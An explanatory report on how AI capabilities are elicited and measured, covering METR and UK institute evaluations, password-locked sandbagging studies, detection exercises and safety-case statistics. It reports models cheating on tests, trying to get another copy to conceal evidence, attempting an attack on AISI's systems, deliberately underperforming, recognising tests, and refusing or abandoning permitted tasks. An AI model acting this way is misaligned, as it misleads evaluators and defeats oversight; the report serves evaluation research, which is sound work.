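The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning on the scored data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets and refers readers to the UK institute's protocol for details. Testers explore by hand with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They shouldn't look at the scoring set while tuning.

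With 71 tasks, a tester might use 3 for exploring, 50 for tuning and 18 for scoring. Scoring on only 18 tasks makes the result less precise. If the model attempts each of them once and solves 40%, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points in either direction. More attempts per task reduce the error only partly, because 18 tasks are still a small sample of what an attacker might try. This split is only a starting point, and a tester with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share of them.

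Under the UK institute's protocol, researchers run elicitation as an experiment. They measure a baseline (the score before any changes), decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They also record the techniques that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

A baseline is useful only if the tester compares it properly with the new score. Suppose the old prompt solves 7 of the 18 held-out tasks and the new one solves 10, with five tasks solved by both. That leaves five tasks that only the new prompt solves and two that only the old one solves. Only these seven tasks are evidence of which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen about 45% of the time, so this 17-point gain could easily be luck.

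A tester has to make one change at a time and measure after each to learn which change helped. That is rarely possible in a four-day window. A tester who only wants the highest valid score can make ten changes together and check once, on the held-out tasks, that the combination works.

### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a review of 6,390 transcripts from its hacking tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in a ReAct scaffold, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute identified each model only by a letter for its developer and a number.

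Refusals were the most serious fault. In about 30% of its transcripts, model B4 did almost nothing but refuse. It typically submitted its apology through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scaffold treated each apology as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue. Model B5 gave a standard refusal at least once in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the request might break the developer's usage policy.

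Several models also used their tools too little. Almost none of their tool calls had formatting errors, but fewer than 75% of messages from models B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call. After every message without one, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue, which used tokens and filled the context window. Two models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to high.

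Some models gave up on tasks early. The institute used another language model to check each message in ten unsolved tasks, and found that 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a claim that the task was impossible with the information provided, a request for more information, or instructions to the user. Model A1 wrote long letters of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". The newest model from each developer rarely did any of this.

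How much refusals lower a score depends on whether they occur at random or are concentrated on certain tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. If it refuses at random in 30% of attempts, that chance falls to 52%. If it instead refuses every attempt at certain tasks, it scores zero on those tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

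The institute didn't rerun the tests with the faults fixed, so it couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved. It thought B4 might have done much better, which readers couldn't have known from the scores alone.

Automated checks for such faults can be cheap. Reading all 6,390 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 2,130 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The institute's model-based checks cost about £300 for 90 transcripts of failed attempts. At that rate, the full set would cost about £21,000, or less if solved attempts are shorter. A keyword search for common refusal phrases costs almost nothing, and it was enough to confirm the problem with B4.

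### What access each technique needs

A tester may know exactly how to remove an obstacle and lack the access to do it.

| Technique | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and giving worked examples | Ordinary access, with a rate limit high enough for repeated runs |
| Choosing among several answers | A setting that returns several answers at once, or more tokens |
| Removing refusals | A version of the model without safeguards, or permission to train the refusals away |
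| Finding out why an attempt failed | The model's visible reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service, or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) |
| Matching the developer's own best results | Its scaffold, tool formats and recommended settings |

METR's *Resources* says METR could probably improve its agents considerably, especially with access to weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. Testers also need to know that the developer's servers are running the model properly. The international network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores, since a faulty configuration can weaken a model in ways that are hard to notice. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the tester may have to ask the developer for its own results.

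In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, over two weeks. The interface had no setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest at that point, though tokens beyond 5 million made only a modest difference.

METR got access to the model's visible reasoning on the second day, but without a guarantee that OpenAI would delete the data afterwards. This is awkward for a tester that keeps its tasks secret, because a stored copy of them could end up in a later model's training data. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

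METR received the final checkpoint on the fourth day. On the ninth, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's published results for the final model come from runs after that warning, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after it. METR could still use what it had learned about prompts and tools, but it had to collect the scores again.

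METR also checked its own tasks for faults and found seven that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faulty tasks had lowered both estimates without distorting the comparison between the models. METR called the correction highly biased because it had examined only failed runs, and faults that make a task too easy would appear in successful ones.

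#### Where METR relied on OpenAI's word

METR couldn't observe some things from outside, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions about them. It published a summary of the answers, which it assumed were true and did not verify. The table shows four of the answers alongside METR's own evidence.

| What METR needed to know | What OpenAI told METR | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Had training hidden any abilities? | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. | METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning it examined. |
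| Was the visible reasoning honest? | OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The reasoning looked broadly similar to GPT-5's. |
| Did better elicitation exist? | OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically. | OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's. |
| Did other evidence contradict the results? | OpenAI knew of none that did so directly. | The model did about as well as GPT-5 on two long tasks that METR scored by hand. |

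The third answer matters most for elicitation. OpenAI's staff had worked with the model for longer than METR and could have known of a tool that METR would never find in two weeks, so asking them was an easy way to learn about it. But "drastically" does not rule out techniques that help moderately, and the staff could sincerely give an answer that later proved wrong.

METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5, and a time horizon of three or four hours instead of two and a half would not have changed that conclusion. But for a model close to a capability threshold, even a moderate undisclosed gain could change the conclusion.

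### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Researchers can measure the elicitation gap directly by hiding a known ability in a model and checking how much of it each technique recovers. If a model scores 60% before the ability is hidden and 20% after, a technique that raises the score to 50% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password.

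Fine-tuning on correct examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model supplied the answers, performance often stayed well below what the model was capable of, however many examples the researchers used.

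They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no examples and learns only from whether its own answers are right. This recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model initially gave too few correct answers to learn from. Testers could face the same problem with the most dangerous abilities, because although they can write out a solution to an ordinary login fault, they can't demonstrate an attack that no human knows how to carry out.

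#### A test with a time limit

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation under conditions closer to an outside tester's. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. The blue team had 160 person-hours, a week or slightly more for each person, to try prompts, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models.

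One of the two, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, did so only on capture-the-flag challenges. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts. These improved Cedar's performance less than that of some models that were not underperforming, and the team wrote that it was confident Cedar was the only model fit for release.

Fine-tuning on one correct transcript per test reversed that judgement. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the blue team identified it. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on capture-the-flag tasks, and it wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

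Oak's deliberate underperformance had lowered its score by only about 13 points, so the training probably also gave it new abilities. Some models that weren't underperforming deliberately gained about 10 points on certain tests too. Whether testers should count such gains depends on the threat, since someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, but someone using it through a website usually can't.

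Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden performance. A tester given a version without refusals therefore can't assume that it shows everything the model can do.

#### Editing the model from inside

Testers with access to a model's weights have a further option. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They compared activations when a locked model answered well and when it answered badly, and took the average difference as a direction, *v*, with length 1. They then changed each activation *h* as follows:

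*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*·*v*

The edit replaces the activation's position along *v* with *t*, its usual position when the model answers well. In one small model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the gap, which helps explain why earlier, weaker edits of this kind had failed.

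Across eleven password-locked models, the full edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three locked models from an earlier study, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models whose ability had been hidden by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations again each time the model runs. For the eleven models, Le and colleagues used the password to record what good answers looked like inside the model. A real tester has no password and would first need another way to get some good answers.

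#### How far the results carry over

Fine-tuning on correct examples is the most widely used way to recover a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The method's high recovery rates may partly reflect how researchers hid the abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when the lock hiding an ability breaks easily, a technique's success shows that the lock was weak and gives little reason to expect the technique to work on more capable models. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in small models trained on a toy task. Those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

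Despite this objection, the evidence still counts against prompting. Seventeen kinds of prompt failed to expose Cedar, although one training example was enough to restore its performance. Prompts may do no better at eliciting abilities that are harder to reach, and many outside testers can do little besides prompt the model.

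## When the model's own behaviour distorts the test

A tester with plenty of time, a good scaffold and a large token budget still has to assume that the model is trying to do the task as set. In a test that asks it to break into a web server and retrieve a hidden flag, the model might cheat by getting the flag from the testing software instead, which raises its score if nobody notices. It might also find a fault in the server's login and deliberately leave it alone, which is called sandbagging and lowers its score. Or it might recognise that the server is part of a test. Recognition alone doesn't affect the result, but a model that then behaves more cautiously will look safer than it is, and if it refuses more often it will also look less skilled.

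Extra resources don't automatically fix any of these problems. A longer attempt gives the model more chances to cheat, and a larger token budget doesn't stop a model from holding back.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not get a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in its June 2026 evaluation because the model cheated too often, even though OpenAI had given METR fairly generous access. METR had the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved.

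METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It then has to decide how to score that run, and the choice can affect the result more than anything the model did without cheating.

| Length of task for a person | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 | 1 | 0 |
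| 8 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 hours | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The tester can count the four cheating runs as failures, exclude them, or count them as successes. METR finds the 50% time horizon by fitting a smooth curve to the results, but for this example it is enough to draw straight lines between neighbouring points, with time on a logarithmic scale, and find where they cross 50%.

| Cheating runs | 2 hours | 8 hours | 30 hours | All runs | 50% time horizon |
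|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 75% | 33% | 0% | 40% | About 4.6 hours |
| Left out | 75% | 50% | No data | 67% | 8 hours |
| Count as successes | 75% | 67% | 100% | 80% | Somewhere above 30 hours |

The same ten runs give a horizon of under five hours if cheating counts as failure, or one too long for these tasks to measure if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating runs avoids that choice but leaves no runs on the longest task and only two on the 8-hour task. If the one failure among those two had been a success, the success rate would never have fallen to 50%, and the tester could not have calculated a horizon.

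METR's real results followed the same pattern.

| Cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval for that method extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, which is far beyond the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks.

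The 11.3-hour estimate is accurate if the model cheated only on tasks it couldn't do. If it sometimes cheated because a shortcut was quicker, it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, in which case the estimate would be too low. The transcript of a cheating run often can't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, because it doesn't contain an honest attempt. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could find a different rate of cheating in the same model.

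The measurements had sources of uncertainty besides cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That model had already solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR updated its measurements with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. But longer tasks don't settle how to score a run in which the model cheated.

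#### Misbehaviour that is easy to see

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI detected the incidents and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, such as a model that systematically seeks power. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

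The inference holds only if serious misbehaviour would be as visible as cheating. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A traditional pre-deployment test can't rule this out.

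### Cheating in the UK institute's tests

Other models have behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cyber tests, which the institute analysed in detail, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

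These rates are lower bounds, because AISI used another language model to search the transcripts and it may have missed some cases, although AISI had checked it against examples that staff found by hand. The rates also count all attempts to cheat, many of which may have gained the model nothing. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated them.

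More capable models didn't cheat more often in AISI's tests. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a lot, so a tester can't predict how often a model will cheat from its general ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in tasks slightly more often at higher reasoning effort, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. Testers usually raise the reasoning effort to bring out a model's best work, so good elicitation may also increase cheating.

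Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules. Reading the chain of thought also missed many cases, because the models often cheated without writing anything about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so a clearer rule in the prompt might not have stopped it.

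A fault in the test can lead a model to cheat. AISI once made a task impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly, and the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert at the institute, though it did no damage. A setup fault would usually cause only a spurious failure, but this one also led to an attempted attack on AISI's systems. The institute has since strengthened their security.

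Checking for cheating takes up time that testers may not have. In a full time-horizon evaluation, METR makes about 1,000 runs, flags suspicious ones with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review them. If the software flagged 14% of the runs, close to AISI's rate for GPT-5.4, and two people each spent 20 minutes on every flagged run, the reviews would take about 93 hours, enough to occupy three people for an entire four-day testing window. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

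### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can look for it in what a model writes while it works. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in Apollo's scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures from the original reports. The figures leave out cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in writing.

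Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by asking them directly. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was likely to be part of a benchmark. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

Li and colleagues summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

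Li and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89, compared with up to 0.83 in a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues. The increase doesn't prove that models improved, because Li and colleagues used different transcripts and chose the best questions for each model. They found that using a fixed set of questions can lower a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08, more than the 0.06 difference between the two studies.

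A model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many mistakes. If its scores for test and real transcripts formed two bell curves of equal width, it could correctly identify about 81% of tests while mistaking about 19% of real conversations for tests. If it held back whenever it suspected a test, it would also hold back in about a fifth of its real work, where users might notice. Before release there are no users to notice, and tests that involve tools may be easier to recognise. Needham and colleagues found an AUROC of up to 0.95 for those tests.

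Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without being asked. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

#### Whether recognition changes the result

Models that remark on being tested tend to refuse more and get better safety scores, according to studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). The remark may not be the cause, because a crude request for help with a crime looks like a test and is also easy to refuse. Remarks and refusals would therefore often occur together even if neither affected the other.

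Experiments that try to separate them disagree. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added such remarks to models' reasoning or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same paper cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered the models' internal activity instead. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

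Part of the disagreement may come from how awareness is measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. A model that scores highly when asked to spot tests may therefore be no more likely than other models to change its behaviour during one.

Recognising the web-server task as a test is usually harmless, since testers often tell the model that the server is a practice machine. Recognition matters much more when the tester wants to know how a model would behave unobserved, as in Apollo's tests for scheming. A study cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Recognition would damage a capability test mainly if the model had some reason to do badly.

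### Trying to detect sandbagging

The UK institute's exercise with five models, two of which hid some of their ability, is the best available evidence of how well testers can detect sandbagging, and the testers did badly. Taylor and colleagues also held an easier practice round with five other models, two of which underperformed.

| Round | What the testers could use | Person-hours | Underperforming models caught | Other models wrongly suspected |
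|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Transcripts and prompts | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Main exercise, first phase | The same, plus internal activity | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Main exercise, second phase | The same, plus fine-tuning | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The testers judged only one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the main exercise and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct judgements half of the time. The testers caught Oak only in the first phase and Cedar only in the second.

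The exercise is more useful for comparing kinds of access than for estimating a general detection rate. In a commentary on the exercise, Taylor and Bloom say that ten models and one team of testers are too few for such an estimate.

Transcripts and prompts, which outside testers almost always have, worked in the practice round but mostly misled the team in the main exercise. Access to the models' internal activity was more promising. The team used probes, simple programs that score how closely this activity resembles that of a model giving dishonest answers. Cedar scored high on many tests, which would have exposed it, but the team didn't trust the result because the probes gave no useful signal for Oak and harmless quirks in other models set off false alarms.

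Fine-tuning, as described earlier, was the most effective method, but AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that it may be impractical for open-ended tasks where a perfect solution is hard to write out. AISI adds that developers often don't let outside testers see a model's internal activity or train it.

### Why a low score usually has a duller explanation

AISI's models cheated without anyone telling them to, but most of the evidence for sandbagging comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model was instructed to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and to keep quiet about it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another in which researchers asked models to aim for a particular score. Such experiments show that a model can lower its score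 on purpose, which sandbagging requires, but they reveal little about how often a model would do so unasked.

Taylor and colleagues point out that models have also schemed in experiments, but in scenarios that researchers designed for the purpose. They think basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they tried to sandbag. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning it read from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is limited reassurance, since the testers who read Cedar's transcripts found nothing suspicious either.

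Ordinary faults are common, as GPT-4o's spurious failures and the refusals in the UK institute's hacking tests showed. A tester who sees a surprisingly low score should therefore check the tools, the prompts and the token budget before suspecting the model of hiding its abilities.

A model may also simply be weak. To make Yew, one of the models in the exercise, researchers padded a copy of a small public model so that it looked larger. Yew was doing as well as it could, but the testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and thought it very suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They ended the exercise 95% confident that it was sandbagging, although the rules rewarded firm answers and may have inflated that figure.

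Even a large gain from fine-tuning is weak evidence of sandbagging if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 sandbag on a test. Fine-tuning raises the score by at least 10 points in 95% of those models, and in 30% of the others because they were poorly elicited. The gain would appear in 19 sandbagging models and 294 others, so only about 6% of the models that improved would have been sandbagging. The true rates are unknown, but the exercise produced false alarms of this kind.

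Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that the planted underperformance in their exercise had the same structure as ordinary poor elicitation, in that the model does better once the tester changes something. Real sandbagging might be easier to detect, because a model would probably have to reason about when to hold back, and its written reasoning could reveal this. But it might be harder to remove if the model adapted to resist elicitation.

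A tester may not need to know why a model scored poorly to estimate what it can do. Taylor and Bloom suggest that developers train a model on a few correct examples before testing it for dangerous abilities, which would raise its score whether it was sandbagging or just poorly elicited. But AISI wants to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways that a corrected score wouldn't reveal.

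## What a failed test says about danger

When a model fails every test of a dangerous ability, its developer still needs an argument that connects those failures to safety. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

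For a capability threshold, the argument has four premises:

1. The test tasks match the threat, so a model that fails them can't do the dangerous thing either.
2. The tester's elicitation was at least as good as a relevant attacker's would be.
3. The model made enough attempts for its failures to mean something.
4. Nothing important will change after release.

If all four conditions hold, the model is below the threshold. If any fails, the model may still be harmless, but the tests haven't shown that it is.

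*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a high standard for arguing that a model is not dangerous because it failed a test. The model must still fail after fine-tuning on the tasks, and it must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it. Few outside testers can check either condition in a week.

### Whether the tasks match the threat

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) starts from a description of an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In its example, a model helps someone without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators then choose safer stand-ins, known as proxy tasks.

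*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the real attack requires the same ability. In the web-server task, a model that never finds the login fault gets no flag, and that result is correct. But an attacker could still get into the server by using the same model to write an email that tricks the administrator into revealing the password.

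Testers can work with security experts to list other routes like this one. Barnett and Thiergart think such a list could be enough for deliberate misuse, because it only needs to include the routes attackers would think of, though a well-funded government might think of many. They see no way to justify assuming the list is complete for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no human has considered.

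*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once to calculate an upper limit on the chance of meeting a type that testers haven't yet seen. If six types of failure appear once each in 300 sessions, a standard estimate of the chance that the next session contains a new type is 6/300, or 2%. This method works if testers sample from the same kind of use that will follow the release. It is much less informative about attackers, who look for unusual cases on purpose.

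### Whether the elicitation matches an attacker's

To rule out misuse, testers have to get more out of a model than attackers will, but they don't have to find the most it could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. Access to a version without safeguards gives testers an advantage, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights.

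Attackers can improve a model cheaply. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took a public model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and tested it on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single attempt. They then tried five ways to improve it without outside help:

- making more attempts
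- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Less than $36 of computing raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80%. Rewriting the prompt worked best.

Part of this gain came from comparing several attempts with one. That comparison is fair if the attacker can reset the target, for example by copying a locked file and attacking the copy, but not if the target is a live server that locks accounts after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing these two situations separately. They also say evaluators should raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

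### What zero successes can prove

If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

3/*n* gives nearly the same answer for more than about 30 attempts. Five failures, a common number in the studies described earlier, are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time.

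Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At $10 per attempt, the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, 100 attempts would cost $1,000. A tester who made only ten attempts would have about an 82% chance of seeing no success.

#### When attempts are not independent

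The formula assumes that every attempt is a separate piece of evidence about the same success rate. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 12 hacking tasks and all 60 fail. Five failures at one task are little evidence about the others. Even if five attempts were always enough to reveal that the model can solve a task, the tester would have only 12 independent results. The upper limit on the share of similar tasks the model can solve would then be 22%, not the 5% that the formula gives for 60 attempts.

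Developers often publish zero results without the information readers need for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and the model had between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. If a developer reports 0% without a count or a rounding rule, readers can't even tell whether the model ever succeeded.

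These limits also apply only to the setup tested. If a scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions, the model may fail 60 times out of 60, and the formula will still give an upper limit of 5%. Another 60 attempts with the same fault would lower the limit without adding evidence of safety.

#### How far a failure should change someone's mind

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A good test would find the ability in 90% of models that have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If this test doesn't find the ability, the chance that the model has it drops to about 5%. A poor test with the same false-alarm rate might find the ability in only 30% of models that have it. If that test doesn't find the ability, the chance drops only to 25%.

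Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of comparison to tests that count harmful answers to a set of prompts. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only about a quarter.

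A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur also shows why better elicitation can help more than extra prompts. At the rarer pair of rates, matching the evidence from one failure on a test like the good one above would take about 4,400 prompts. For a tester with four days, this favours repairing the scaffold before running more attempts with it.

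### A threshold case

AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million shows how the budget and the number of attempts can mislead a tester together. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.64, doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of points, it adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4. The success rate at a budget of *B* million tokens is then

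5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B*/2) percent.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 60% |
| 5 million | 12% | 27% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 15% |
| 20 million | 23% | 7% |
| 50 million | 30% | 3% |

The model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would place it just below the threshold, while those who allowed 20 million would place it above.

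With 2 million tokens and ten attempts, a tester would probably see no successes. The 95% upper limit on the success rate would then be 26%, which is lower than the 30% that the model reaches with 50 million tokens. The 26% limit would be correct for a budget of 2 million tokens but wrong as a limit on what the model can do with a larger one.

A real curve may bend, and a threshold rarely depends on one success rate. But the example could happen with an ordinary model and a careful tester, given a testing budget that was normal until recently and an attacker willing to spend about $10 per attempt.

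### What can change after release

A tester's results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and others studied gains from techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They found that a single technique often helps with only a narrow range of tasks, but several together might help with a wider range. They also expected the gains to grow as people improved existing techniques and invented new ones.

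An early case from cybersecurity shows that such gains can be large. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in a test called CyberSecEval 2. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has set aside room for.) Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. A safety margin of 20 or 30 percentage points would not have covered this increase.

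Recent gains have mostly been smaller. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the scaffolds of other models, whose weights stayed fixed. Success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 14.5%. On simulated household tasks, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0%, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2%. The reported scores come from the best round of rewriting, so luck may account for part of the gain.

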